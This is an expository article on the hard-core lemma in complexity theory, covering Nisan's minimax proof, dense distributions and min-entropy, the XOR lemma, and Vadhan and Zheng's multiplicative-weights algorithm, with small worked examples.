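# The hard-core lemma, the dense model theorem and weak regularity: minimax proofs and what bounded testers can certify

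## Average-case hardness, density and bounded testers

The hard-core lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995, belongs to computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing power problems require. It concerns functions that every small circuit computes incorrectly on at least a small fraction of inputs. Any such function has a sizeable set of inputs on which all somewhat smaller circuits do little better than guessing. Two theorems from other parts of mathematics are closely related. The dense model theorem is a step in Ben Green and Terence Tao's proof that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions, and the weak regularity lemma of Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan approximates any dense graph by a simple one. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, list all three among the consequences of a single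 theorem that Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved in 2009. Each result is about what a limited class of tests can detect, so the definitions start with the tests.

### Circuits as testers

A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns one of two values, written as 0 and 1 or as -1 and +1, whichever is more convenient. A Boolean circuit computes such a function with a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates. For example, the exclusive-or of two bits is (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), which takes four gates. Circuit size here means the number of gates. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, also count the input nodes, which gives the exclusive-or circuit size six, while Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan count wires, which gives it size seven. If a circuit reads every input bit and each gate has at most two incoming wires, the three counts differ only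 by small constant factors.

Every function on n bits has a circuit, since a circuit can store the full table of 2^n answers. Most functions have no circuit much smaller than that, as Bun (2023) shows by counting in *Karp-Lipton, Circuit Lower Bounds, Restricted Circuit Classes*. At most 2^(4s log s) circuits have size s. For s = 2^n/(5n), that is at most 2^(0.8 · 2^n) circuits, while there are 2^(2^n) functions, so almost every function needs a larger circuit. The count does not identify a particular hard function, however, and Bun notes that the field lacks good techniques for proving that an explicit function needs large general circuits. The theorems in this area therefore assume hardness.

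A single ordinary program handles inputs of every length. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so solving a problem at all lengths takes a family of circuits, one per length. The circuits need not resemble one another, and there need not be any way to find them. Complexity theorists call such a model non-uniform. Arora and Barak prove that polynomial-size circuit families solve exactly the same problems as polynomial-time programs that also receive a polynomially long "advice" string, which depends only on the input's length. All 2^n inputs of length n share the same advice, but it can still be powerful. For example, given a row of n ones as input, no algorithm can decide for every n whether the n-th computer program outputs 1 on that input, but a circuit family can, because each circuit needs only one built-in bit.

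The circuit model suits these proofs, though it may seem too powerful. Only finitely many functions on n bits have circuits of size at most s, so theorems about finite games apply to them. To prove that a small circuit exists, we also only need to show that some choice of built-in constants works, not how to find them.

From here on, a *tester* is a function from a fixed class F, usually the circuits up to some size. It can predict the value of another function or distinguish two objects. Much of the literature uses the term "distinguisher" instead.

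### Mild hardness and an eight-input example

A function f is δ-hard for F if every tester in F gets it wrong on at least a fraction δ of the inputs. That is, Pr[c(x) = f(x)] ≤ 1 - δ for every c in F, where x is a uniformly random input. This is average-case hardness. Worst-case hardness requires only that each small circuit make at least one mistake, which corresponds to δ = 2^(-n) for n-bit inputs. If F contains the two constant functions, δ cannot exceed 1/2, because one of them is right on at least half the inputs. Casacuberta and colleagues call the hardness weak when δ is modest, and strong when δ is 1/2 - ε for a small ε, so that no tester does noticeably better than random guessing.

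A domain of eight inputs, with two testers c1 and c2, is large enough to show most of what matters.

| Input | f | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| 7 | +1 | +1 | -1 |
| 8 | -1 | +1 | -1 |

Tester c1 is wrong only on input 8, and c2 only on input 7. Each is wrong on one input in eight, so f is 1/8-hard for the class consisting of c1 and c2.

Every rule that works only from the outputs of c1 and c2 is wrong on at least one of the eight inputs. c1 outputs +1 on both 7 and 8, and c2 outputs -1 on both, so the rule must return the same answer on 7 as on 8, while f takes different values there. Therefore f remains 1/8-hard for the larger class of all combinations of c1 and c2.

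### Density and min-entropy

Describing where a function is hard requires a notion of a large set of inputs, and the proofs are simpler if an input can belong to the set partially. A *measure* assigns each input x a weight μ(x) between 0 and 1, and its density is its average weight, E[μ(x)]. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) uses this definition of density to state the hard-core lemma. An ordinary set is a measure whose weights are all 0 or 1, and its density is the fraction of the domain it covers.

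Dividing a measure by its total weight gives a probability distribution. If the density is δ, the total weight is δ2^n, so no input receives probability above 1/(δ2^n), which is 1/δ times its probability under the uniform distribution. The general definition keeps just this bound. Distribution A is *δ-dense* in distribution B if, for every x,

Pr[A = x] ≤ (1/δ) · Pr[B = x].

When B is uniform, some authors call A δ-smooth, including Kumar (2025) in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*. If a distribution D is δ-dense in the uniform distribution, one can also convert it back to a measure, since the weights μ(x) = δ2^n · D(x) never exceed 1 and have density δ.

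*Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets* (Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues, 2008) gives a more intuitive reading. A is δ-dense in B when one can sample from B by drawing from A with probability δ and from some other distribution the rest of the time. The other distribution must be (B - δA)/(1 - δ), and its probabilities are non-negative exactly when the displayed inequality holds.

In the eight-input example, if inputs 7 and 8 have weight 1 and the others have weight 0, the density is 1/4. The distribution then puts probability 1/2 on each of the two inputs, four times the uniform probability of 1/8. If the other six inputs have weight 1/3 instead, the total weight rises to 4 and the density to 1/2. Inputs 7 and 8 then have probability 1/4 each, and the other six have probability 1/12 each.

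Cryptographers more often express the same idea as entropy. The *min-entropy* of a distribution D is log(1/p), where p is the largest probability D gives to any single point and the logarithm has base 2. It measures, in bits, how hard the likeliest outcome is to guess. The uniform distribution on n-bit strings has p = 2^(-n) and min-entropy n. For a general D on n-bit strings, being δ-dense in the uniform distribution means

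p ≤ 2^(-n)/δ,

and taking the logarithm of the reciprocal of both sides turns this into

log(1/p) ≥ n - log(1/δ).

Both steps are reversible, so D is δ-dense in the uniform distribution if and only if its min-entropy is at least n - log(1/δ). If the density is 2^(-t), the min-entropy is therefore at most t bits below n. The two distributions in the last paragraph are over eight points, so n = 3. Their min-entropies are 1 bit, which is 3 - log 4, and 2 bits, which is 3 - log 2.

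The games below use the fact that a mixture of δ-dense distributions is again δ-dense, since an average of numbers below a bound stays below it. Nandakumar (2023) points out in *Impagliazzo hardcore predicate lemma* that the distributions δ-dense in the uniform distribution are exactly the mixtures of uniform distributions on sets of δ2^n inputs, provided δ2^n is a whole number. Finitely many uniform distributions therefore generate all of the infinitely many δ-dense ones.

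### Indistinguishability and pseudorandomness

Two distributions A and B are *ε-indistinguishable* by F if every tester has nearly the same average on both, meaning |E[c(A)] - E[c(B)]| ≤ ε for every c in F. A distribution is *ε-pseudorandom* for F if it is ε-indistinguishable from the uniform distribution. Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues work with an arbitrary class F, and which distributions are indistinguishable depends heavily on that class. If F contains only constant functions, any two distributions are indistinguishable, but if it contains all functions from the domain to {0, 1}, only distributions that are close in statistical distance are. In the example, a source that always produces input 7 and one that always produces input 8 are perfectly indistinguishable by c1 and c2, although they have no outcome in common.

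Pseudorandom distributions can be extremely sparse. If we draw m strings at random and let R be a uniformly random choice from this list, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the average of a fixed {0, 1}-valued tester on the list differs from its average on the whole domain by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(-2mε²). Once m exceeds ln(2|F|)/(2ε²), these probabilities sum to less than 1 over the class F, so for some list the two averages are within ε for every tester in F. For circuits of size s, the list needs on the order of (s log s)/ε² of the 2^n strings.

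The definition carries over from distributions to functions. Functions g and h are ε-indistinguishable by F if |E[c(x)(g(x) - h(x))]| ≤ ε for every tester c, with x drawn from a stated distribution on inputs. A function whose values are not whole labels stands for a randomised one. With labels -1 and +1, for example, the constant 0 represents a fair coin tossed afresh at every input. This gives a useful link to hardness. For functions with values -1 and +1,

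Pr[c(x) = f(x)] = 1/2 + E[c(x)f(x)]/2.

If F contains the negation of each of its testers, then f is ε-indistinguishable from the fair coin exactly when no tester predicts f with probability above 1/2 + ε/2. Strong hardness is therefore equivalent to looking like random noise. Casacuberta and colleagues credit this equivalence to Andrew Yao.

### The minimax theorem

The remaining tool comes from game theory. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the row player chooses a row i of a table M, the column player chooses a column j, and the row player receives M(i, j) from the column player. A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's pure strategies.

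In a game on inputs 7 and 8 from the example, the row player chooses a tester and the column player chooses an input. The row player receives 1 if the tester is right on that input and 0 if it is wrong.

| | Input 7 | Input 8 |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1 | 0 |
| c2 | 0 | 1 |

No pair of pure choices is stable, and a player who must announce a pure choice loses outright. The column player's best reply to c1 is input 8, and the row player's best reply to input 8 is c2. The column player's best reply to c2 is input 7, and the row player's best reply to input 7 is c1 again.

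Mixing removes the disadvantage of announcing first. If the row player announces a mixture of c1 with probability p and c2 with probability 1 - p, the chance of being right is p on input 7 and 1 - p on input 8. The column player picks the input with the smaller chance, so the row player does best with p = 1/2, which guarantees a 1/2 chance of being right. Similarly, a column player who must announce first chooses each input with probability 1/2, which limits the row player to a 1/2 chance.

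John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two orders of play always agree in this way:

max_p min_j Σ_i p(i)M(i, j) = min_q max_i Σ_j q(j)M(i, j).

Here p ranges over mixtures of rows and q over mixtures of columns, and the common number is the *value* of the game. The left side cannot exceed the right, because moving second with knowledge of the other player's choice never hurts. The nontrivial part of the theorem is that moving second does not help either. Lipton and Young observe in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that the player who moves second does not need to mix, so the inner minimum and maximum run over single columns and rows.

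The minimax theorem is so useful in complexity theory because it reverses the order of "for every" and "there is". Suppose that for every distribution on inputs there is a tester that is right with probability at least v. Then the right-hand side is at least v, so the left-hand side is too. This means that a single mixture of testers is right with probability at least v on every input, and therefore under every distribution. In the small game, for example, either c1 or c2 is right at least half the time under any distribution on inputs 7 and 8, but which one depends on the distribution. An even mixture of the two is right half the time under all of them.

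Yao applied the theorem to a game between programs and inputs, in which each entry measures the resources a program uses on an input. Lipton and Young state explicitly that the expected resource use of the best randomised program on its worst input equals the average resource use of the best deterministic program on the hardest distribution of inputs.

The argument also works when the column player may use only δ-dense distributions. The columns are then the uniform distributions on sets of δ2^n inputs, a finite list, and their mixtures are exactly the δ-dense distributions. The conclusion is weaker, because the mixture of testers does well under every δ-dense distribution but may do badly on individual inputs, as long as there are not too many of them. Reingold and colleagues describe this as a way to "switch quantifiers", and note that the single object that works everywhere is a mixture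 of testers, which need not belong to F. Von Neumann's theorem also gives no useful limit on how many testers the mixture requires.

### Scattered errors or a common hard set

Suppose f is δ-hard for circuits of size s. Gopalan and colleagues ask what property of f might explain this, and Nandakumar contrasts two possible answers.

Each circuit fails on a fraction δ of the inputs, but different circuits might fail on different inputs. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) make the same observation in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* for circuits that each err on 1% of inputs. The sets of mistakes might even be disjoint, in which case a few circuits would together solve every input, and no input would be hard in itself.

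Alternatively, f might have a single hard set on which every circuit of the given size is wrong about half the time, while f may be easy everywhere else. Such a set of density 2δ would fully account for the hardness, because an error rate of 1/2 on a fraction 2δ of the domain gives an overall error rate of δ.

Such a set always exists for a single circuit. Kumar describes a construction that takes the inputs on which the circuit errs and adds equally many on which it is right. In the eight-input example, inputs 1 and 8 form such a set for c1, which is right on 1 and wrong on 8, but not for c2, which is right on both. A set built from one circuit's mistakes may therefore be easy for another, and mild hardness, as defined, gives only a separate set for each circuit. The hard-core lemma settles whether mild hardness also implies that there is one set, or one measure, that is hard for all the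 circuits at once.

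## The hard-core lemma proved with the minimax theorem

Mild hardness does imply a single measure that is hard for all circuits at once, as long as those circuits are somewhat smaller than the ones in the hypothesis. Nandakumar proves a version with explicit sizes. Let f be a Boolean function on n bits that is δ-hard for circuits of size S, and let ε be positive. Then there is a distribution D, δ-dense in the uniform distribution, such that for x drawn from D

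Pr[C(x) = f(x)] ≤ 1/2 + ε for every circuit C of size at most s = ε²S/(100n).

Such a D is a *hard-core distribution*, and the corresponding measure, with weights μ(x) = δ2^n · D(x), is a *hard-core measure*.

For example, suppose every circuit of 10^12 gates gets a function on 1,000 bits wrong on at least 1% of inputs, and let ε be 0.1. Then s is 100,000. There is a distribution under which no input has more than 100 times its uniform probability and no circuit of up to 100,000 gates is right more than 60% of the time.

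D may depend on f, δ, ε and S, but the same D has to work for every circuit. If each circuit could have its own D, the lemma would be trivial, because a circuit of size s is wrong on at least δ2^n inputs and is never right under the uniform distribution on δ2^n of those inputs. Skórski (2015), in *A New Approximate Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography*, calls this easy version the "weak statement" and the version with one shared distribution the "dream statement", and the hard part is getting from the first to the second.

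The conclusion applies only to D, and f may still be 99% predictable under the uniform distribution. D may also change with ε. Ben-David and Blais (2020), in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*, point out that a function can be hard to compute with small error on a distribution where doing slightly better than guessing is trivial. For several models of computation, they construct a single distribution on which the function is hard at all error levels. They also prove an improved hard-core lemma.

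Gopalan and colleagues state the lemma as an either-or statement, so it applies to any class of testers and any distribution on inputs. Either one can compute f on a fraction 1 - δ of inputs by averaging O(log(1/δ)/ε²) testers from the class and comparing the average with a threshold, or f has a hard-core measure. Their measure has density 2δ, which is the best possible, and they credit this density to Thomas Holenstein's 2005 work. Nisan's proof has the same two cases.

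### Where the lemma came from

Impagliazzo was studying how repetition affects hardness. If every small circuit fails on 1% of a problem's instances, does it fail proportionally more often when it has to solve many independent instances together? Yao's XOR lemma was a classical positive answer for Boolean functions. By this lemma, the exclusive-or of f(x1), ..., f(xk) on k independent inputs is close to unpredictable if f is mildly hard and k is large.

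Impagliazzo presented a preliminary version of his result at a conference in Aarhus on 16 August 1994, and *Complexity Theory* (Skyum, 1994) printed it with the other conference material. He explains there that he mainly wanted to know whether the k inputs had to be fully independent. He had made little progress on that question, but had found a lemma that gave a new proof of Yao's result. His statement gives a hard-core set of at least δ2^n inputs for circuits of size dε²δ²S, where d is an absolute constant. The only proof in this version is his own, a step-by-step procedure of the kind that machine-learning researchers call boosting. When he published the lemma in *Hard-Core Distributions for Somewhat Hard Problems* (1995), he included a second proof, by Noam Nisan, who had lectured in Aarhus on the morning of 16 August.

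The short derivation of the XOR lemma in the course notes *Amplifying Hardness* (2006) shows why a common hard distribution is so useful. Since D is δ-dense, one can sample a uniform input by drawing from D with probability δ and from some other distribution otherwise. If all k inputs are drawn this way, the probability that none of them comes from D is (1 - δ)^k.

Otherwise at least one does, say x1. Fix the remaining k - 1 inputs at whatever values suit the circuit best. Their labels are now constants, so a circuit that predicts the exclusive-or of all k labels also predicts f(x1), after at most one negation. But x1 comes from D, so a circuit of size below s is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε. Overall, then, no such circuit predicts the exclusive-or with probability above

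1/2 + ε + (1 - δ)^k.

For δ = 0.01 and k = 1,000, the last term is about 0.00004. The argument needs the same D to work for every circuit, because the circuit left after fixing k - 1 inputs could be any circuit of its size.

### Nisan's game

In Nisan's game, one player picks a circuit C of size at most s, and the other picks a δ-dense distribution D. The distribution player then pays the circuit player Pr[C(x) = f(x)], for x drawn from D. (*Amplifying Hardness* names the circuit player Noam and the distribution player Russell.)

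Von Neumann's theorem requires finitely many pure strategies on each side. There are finitely many circuits of size at most s, and the distribution player needs only the uniform distributions on sets of δ2^n inputs, whose mixtures are all of the δ-dense distributions. (The proof takes δ2^n to be a whole number.)

A mixed strategy for the distribution player is itself a permitted D, because averaging keeps every probability below the bound 1/(δ2^n). However, a random choice among circuits of size s is usually not equivalent to any circuit of size s. Skórski observes that if both sides were closed under mixing, the minimax theorem would immediately turn the weak statement into the dream statement. Because the circuits are not closed under mixing, most of the proof consists of replacing a mixture of circuits with a single circuit.

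Let v be the value of the game. If v ≤ 1/2 + ε, the distribution player has an optimal D under which every circuit of size s computes f with probability at most 1/2 + ε. This D is the required hard-core distribution. The proof uses the hardness of f only to rule out the other case, v > 1/2 + ε.

### If the circuit player wins

Suppose instead that v > 1/2 + ε. Then the circuit player has an optimal mixture M of circuits of size at most s that is right with probability at least v under every δ-dense distribution. Let a(x) be the probability that a circuit drawn from M is right on input x.

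M may still do badly on some inputs, because a δ-dense distribution cannot put all its probability on a few of them. An input x is *bad* if a(x) ≤ 1/2 + ε and *good* otherwise. If there were δ2^n or more bad inputs, the uniform distribution on them would give each a probability of at most 1/(δ2^n), so it would be δ-dense and the distribution player could choose it. M would then be right with probability equal to the average of a(x) over the bad inputs, which is at most 1/2 + ε and so less than v. That contradicts the choice of M, so fewer than δ2^n inputs are bad.

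This step determines how dense the hard-core distribution can be. The final circuit may fail on the bad inputs, so there must be fewer of them than the δ2^n errors that the hypothesis guarantees. The distribution player must therefore be able to use any set of δ2^n inputs.

### The majority vote

M may involve an enormous number of circuits, but a moderate sample from it does almost as well. Draw t circuits independently from M, and on each input output the answer that most of them give, counting a tie as a mistake. On a good input, each of the t circuits is right with probability above 1/2 + ε. The vote can fail only if the fraction of correct circuits falls more than ε below its expectation. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the Chernoff bounds, limits the probability of this to

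e^(-2tε²).

With t = n/ε², rounded up, the bound is at most e^(-2n). There are at most 2^n good inputs, so by the union bound the vote fails on at least one of them with probability at most 2^n · e^(-2n), which is less than 1. Some list of t circuits therefore gives a vote that is right on every good input. This vote can be wrong only on bad inputs, and there are fewer than δ2^n of them, so it computes f on more than a fraction 1 - δ of the domain.

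The vote contradicts the hypothesis only if a circuit of size S can compute it, so s must be smaller than S. Nandakumar uses t = 50n/ε², which is more than the calculation above needs. With s = ε²S/(100n), the t circuits use at most ts = S/2 gates. Counting the votes takes a number of gates proportional to t, so the remaining S/2 = ts gates are enough once s exceeds a small constant. The complete circuit has size at most S and is wrong on fewer than δ2^n inputs. This contradicts the δ-hardness of f for circuits of size S, so v ≤ 1/2 + ε and the hard-core distribution exists.

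Only this last step uses the δ-hardness of f, which must hold against votes among small circuits as well as against individual ones. Blanc and colleagues point out that all known proofs lose circuit size because each assumes that there is no hard-core set and builds a larger circuit to refute the hardness of f.

The proof also relies on circuits being non-uniform, since it shows only that a suitable list of t circuits exists. Impagliazzo remarked in 1994 that the lemma holds for any starting distribution on inputs and for any non-uniform model of computation in which one can take majorities.

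The combined circuit takes a majority vote because there is usually no way to check an answer to a yes-or-no function. In the preliminary version that Skyum printed, Impagliazzo compares this general case with problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as inverting a one-way function (a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse). For these, we can find a hard-core set by elimination. If some small circuit solves a fraction ε of the remaining instances, we remove the instances it solves and repeat with the rest. As long as a fraction δ of the whole domain remains, each round removes at least a fraction εδ of the domain, so there are at most 1/(εδ) rounds. If the process never reaches a hard-core set, a larger circuit can run all the small ones and output the first solution that passes the check.

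### A smaller sample

The vote needs a sample of n/ε² circuits because it has to be right on every good input. *Amplifying Hardness* removes the dependence on n by allowing the vote a few mistakes on inputs where M does well. The argument gives a reply to each mixture M that the circuit player might announce.

We draw t circuits from M as before. The vote fails on each input with a(x) ≥ 1/2 + ε/2 with probability at most e^(-tε²/2), which is less than εδ if t > 2 ln(1/(εδ))/ε². The expected number of such inputs on which the vote fails is then below εδ2^n, so for some list of t circuits the vote fails on fewer than εδ2^n of them.

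If the vote of that list fits within size S, it is wrong on a set E of at least δ2^n inputs, because f is δ-hard. The distribution player replies to M with the uniform distribution on E, which is δ-dense. Suppose M were right with probability at least 1/2 + ε under this distribution. Since a(x) never exceeds 1, a(x) would have to be at least 1/2 + ε/2 on at least a fraction ε of E. The vote would then be wrong on at least εδ2^n inputs where a(x) ≥ 1/2 + ε/2, but it is wrong on fewer than that. So for every mixture there is a δ-dense distribution under which it is right with probability less than 1/2 + ε, and therefore v ≤ 1/2 + ε.

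For δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, about 1,400 circuits are enough for inputs of any length. The first argument, with t = n/ε², uses 100,000 circuits for 1,000-bit inputs.

### Two testers and three testers

In the eight-input example δ is 1/8, and every distribution on eight points is 1/8-dense, so the distribution player can choose any of them. Both testers are right on inputs 1 to 6, so any probability placed there only helps the tester player. The distribution player therefore uses only inputs 7 and 8, and splitting the probability evenly between them makes each tester right with probability 1/2.

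The set {7, 8} is thus a hard-core set even with ε = 0. Its density is 1/4, twice the 1/8 that Nisan's argument guarantees. No measure of higher density works with ε = 0. Input 8 has weight at most 1, so if the weights add up to T, c1 is wrong with probability at most 1/T, which reaches 1/2 only if T ≤ 2.

The same testers illustrate the other branch of the proof. Suppose the hard-core distribution must be 1/2-dense, so that no input may have probability above 1/4. The even mixture of c1 and c2 is wrong half the time on inputs 7 and 8 and never wrong elsewhere. Since 7 and 8 together have probability at most 1/2, the mixture is right with probability at least 3/4 under every permitted distribution. For ε = 1/8, for example, the bad inputs are 7 and 8, which is fewer than half of the eight. A vote among an odd number of testers drawn from the mixture is right on the other six. This shows only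 that f is not 1/2-hard, which also follows from the fact that each tester alone is wrong on just one input in eight.

For a case in which the vote defeats hardness completely, take three inputs and three testers, each wrong on a different input.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | wrong | right | right |
| Tester 2 | right | wrong | right |
| Tester 3 | right | right | wrong |

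The function is 1/3-hard for this class. But under any distribution, at least one input has probability 1/3 or less, and the tester that fails on that input is right with probability at least 2/3. So for ε below 1/6, no measure of any density is hard-core. The even mixture of the three testers is right with probability 2/3 on every input, so there are no bad inputs for such an ε. The majority vote of the three testers is right on every input, because only one tester fails on each. Every set of inputs is therefore easy for a class that contains that vote.

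This table is a counterexample to any version of the lemma that covers arbitrary classes and uses the same class in the hypothesis and the conclusion. Casacuberta and colleagues therefore state the lemma with two classes, where the class in the hypothesis is an enlargement of the class in the conclusion.

In both examples the testers make their mistakes on disjoint sets of inputs, so disjoint mistakes alone do not rule out a hard-core set. Whether one exists depends on whether a combination of testers can correct the mistakes. No combination of c1 and c2 can do so, so f stays 1/8-hard for the enlarged class and the lemma applies.

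### From a measure to a set

The optimal distribution in the eight-input example is uniform on a set. In general, the minimax theorem gives a distribution with unequal probabilities, and obtaining a set from it takes one more step. Kumar notes that even the proof of the version with the smallest known loss in circuit size first obtains a distribution.

In the 1994 version, Impagliazzo describes a measure as a "fuzzy" set. We can turn the hard-core measure μ(x) = δ2^n · D(x) into an ordinary set H by including each input x independently with probability μ(x). The weights μ(x) add up to δ2^n, so the expected size of H is δ2^n.

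Now fix a circuit C of size at most s, with labels -1 and +1, and consider the sum of C(x)f(x) over the members of H. This is the number of members on which C is right minus the number on which it is wrong. Its expectation is

Σ μ(x)C(x)f(x) = δ2^n · (2 Pr[C(x) = f(x)] - 1) ≤ 2εδ2^n,

with x drawn from D inside the probability. The sum has 2^n independent terms, one per input, and each term takes either the value 0 or the value C(x)f(x). By Hoeffding's inequality, the sum exceeds its expectation by more than εδ2^n with probability at most

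e^(-2ε²δ²2^n).

The same bound holds for the probability that H falls short of its expected size by more than εδ2^n.

There are at most 2^(4s log s) circuits of size s, so the union bound covers all of them and the size of H if s is at most ε²δ²2^n/(2n). Some set H then avoids all of these failures. If H has fewer than δ2^n members, we add arbitrary inputs until it has that many. This takes at most εδ2^n inputs, which raise the sum for any circuit by at most εδ2^n. For every circuit, correct answers on H now outnumber wrong ones by at most 4εδ2^n. Since H has at least δ2^n members, no circuit of size s is right on more than a fraction 1/2 + 2ε of them. Rounding therefore doubles the margin ε and leaves the density at δ.

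Impagliazzo's preliminary proof takes the probability that H reaches its expected size to be about 1/2, rather than adding inputs in this way. The comment on that estimate reads, "I'm fudging a bit here, I should check this more carefully".

The limit on s is mild. Every function on n bits has a circuit of about 2^n/n gates, so f can be δ-hard for circuits of size S only if S is at most about 2^n/n. The limit therefore holds automatically if s is a small enough constant times ε²δ²S, the size in Impagliazzo's 1994 statement. Nisan's argument gives a hard-core distribution for circuits of size ε²S/(100n), which can be larger when δ is very small. In that range, this rounding argument may cover only some of those circuits.

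Impagliazzo regarded the conversion as a technicality and expected the measure to be enough for every application. The measure is enough for the XOR lemma, because the derivation above uses only a hard-core distribution.

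## Circuit size, constructiveness and other costs of the minimax proof

Nisan's argument shows that a hard-core distribution exists but gives no procedure for finding one. Linear programming can compute optimal strategies from the payoff table, but this table has a row for every small circuit and a column for every set of δ2^n inputs, so it is too large to write down. The optimal strategies may also be too large to write down. The argument also proves hardness only against circuits much smaller than those in the hypothesis.

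### Short near-optimal strategies

An optimal mixture may need as many testers as there are inputs. The example of three testers, each wrong on a different input, extends to N testers and N inputs. The only optimal mixture then gives all N testers equal weight, and it is right with probability 1 - 1/N on every input. Giving any tester more weight would lower this probability on the input where that tester fails. If the inputs are all the n-bit strings, the mixture contains 2^n testers. But an equal mixture of ten of these testers is right with probability at least 0.9 on every input, within 0.1 of the optimum.

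Lipton and Young prove that every large game has a shortcut of this kind. Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the opponent has c pure strategies. Then for every ε > 0 and every

k ≥ ln(c)/(2ε²)

there is a list of k pure strategies, possibly with repeats, such that choosing uniformly from the list guarantees a payoff within ε of the game's value. As in the majority-vote argument, the proof draws the list at random from an optimal mixture. Against each of the c replies, the list falls short by ε or more with probability at most e^(-2kε²). If k exceeds the bound, this is less than 1/c, so some list falls short against none.

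The length of the list depends on how many options the opponent has, not on how many the player has. In Nisan's game, the opponent chooses a set of δ2^n inputs, and there are so many such sets that even the logarithm of their number is exponential in n. However, we only need to count the 2^n single inputs, because a list that comes within ε of the optimal mixture on every input also does so under every distribution over inputs. With c = 2^n, the bound becomes n ln 2/(2ε²). For 1,000-bit inputs and ε = 0.1, that is 34,658 circuits, whatever their size.

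The theorem also gives short strategies for the player who chooses inputs. Suppose every circuit that computes a function on n-bit inputs takes at least C bits to describe, and let s be at most Cε²/(3n). Lipton and Young show that, for large n, there is a single list of s/ε² inputs such that every circuit with an s-bit description is wrong on at least a fraction 1/2 - ε of the list. They call this list an *anti-checker*. With ε = 1/3, the list has 9s inputs, and every such circuit is wrong on at least one sixth of them.

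An anti-checker requires only worst-case hardness, but it contains a vanishing fraction of the domain. It therefore cannot replace a hard-core distribution in the proof of the XOR lemma, where uniformly random inputs must often land in the hard part. Anti-checkers are also difficult to find. Lipton and Young place this task in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which contains all of NP, so their result does not give an efficient algorithm.

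### Playing the game in rounds

*A Uniform Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography* (Vadhan and Zheng, 2013) turns the existence proof into an algorithm that plays the game repeatedly. The distribution player starts with the uniform distribution. In each round, the tester player replies with a tester that does well under the current distribution. The distribution player then multiplies the probability of every input on which that tester was right by a fixed factor slightly below 1, and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. This *multiplicative weight update* shifts probability towards the inputs that tester got wrong.

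The new distribution may violate the density bound, so the distribution player replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(A ‖ B) = E[log(Pr[A = x]/Pr[B = x])],

with x drawn from A. It is zero when A and B are equal and positive otherwise. The *projection* of a distribution B onto a convex set of distributions is the member A of the set with the smallest KL(A ‖ B). For the δ-dense distributions, projecting means multiplying all the probabilities by a common factor and cutting off any that exceed 1/(δ2^n), with the factor chosen to make the total 1. After the last round, the algorithm outputs an equal mixture of all the testers it has seen.

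In the eight-input example, suppose the distribution must be 1/2-dense, so no input may have probability above 1/4. To keep the numbers short, let each update halve the probability of each input the tester gets right, a much larger step than the theorem uses. The first rounds go as follows.

| Round | Inputs 1 to 6, each | Input 7 | Input 8 | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | c1 |
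| 2 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | c2 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1/5 | c1 |
| 4 | 3/32 | 3/16 | 1/4 | c2 |

The update after round 3 gives input 8 probability 1/3. The projection cuts this to 1/4 and multiplies the other probabilities by 9/8. If play continues, the probabilities approach 1/4 on inputs 7 and 8 and 1/12 on each of the others. The replies alternate between c1 and c2, so after an even number of rounds the output mixes them equally, which guarantees a success probability of 3/4.

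The proof bounds the number of rounds by tracking the divergence of any fixed permitted distribution V from the current distribution. If the tester's success probability is g higher under the current distribution than under V, the update reduces the divergence, measured with natural logarithms, by at least ε(g/2 - ε), where ε sets the step size. Projecting onto a convex set that contains V does not increase the divergence. Since an algorithm may have to approximate the projection, Vadhan and Zheng allow an increase of ε².

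The divergence starts at no more than ln(1/δ), because V is δ-dense, and it can never be negative. Adding up the changes over S rounds shows that the average of g is at most

2 ln(1/δ)/(Sε) + 4ε.

With S = log(1/δ)/ε² rounds, this is at most 6ε. If each reply is correct with probability at least v under its round's distribution, the final mixture is correct with probability at least v - 6ε under every permitted V.

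An earlier algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire uses multiplicative updates, but its number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of pure strategies. It would need exponentially many rounds if the strategies were all sets of δ2^n inputs. Vadhan and Zheng's bound has log(1/δ) in place of that logarithm. They took the combination of updates and projections from a proof of the hard-core lemma by Boaz Barak, Moritz Hardt and Satyen Kale.

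### From circuits to algorithms

"Uniform" in the title of Vadhan and Zheng's paper means that one algorithm handles all input lengths. Cryptographers often want to assume only that such algorithms fail, and a proof that shows only that a suitable circuit exists cannot contradict that assumption.

Their uniform hard-core theorem concerns an efficient procedure that turns m random bits into an input x and its label. Suppose that there is no hard-core distribution, meaning that a single algorithm A, given random samples from any 2δ-dense distribution on the m bits, predicts the label with probability above 1/2 + ε. Then another algorithm predicts the label of an ordinary random input with probability above 1 - δ. The assumption and the conclusion are both for infinitely many input lengths. The new algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, 1/δ, 1/ε and the running time of A, and it calls A on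 the order of log(1/δ)/ε² times.

The new algorithm plays the game with A as the tester player. It stores the current distribution as a small circuit that computes the weight of any given string, so it never lists the exponentially many probabilities. To draw a sample, it picks random strings and accepts each with probability equal to its weight. The density is at least 2δ, so this takes at most 1/(2δ) attempts on average. Each round adds one tester and a few arithmetic operations to the circuit. Each string of random bits produces both an input and its label, so the algorithm can check where a tester was right without computing f.

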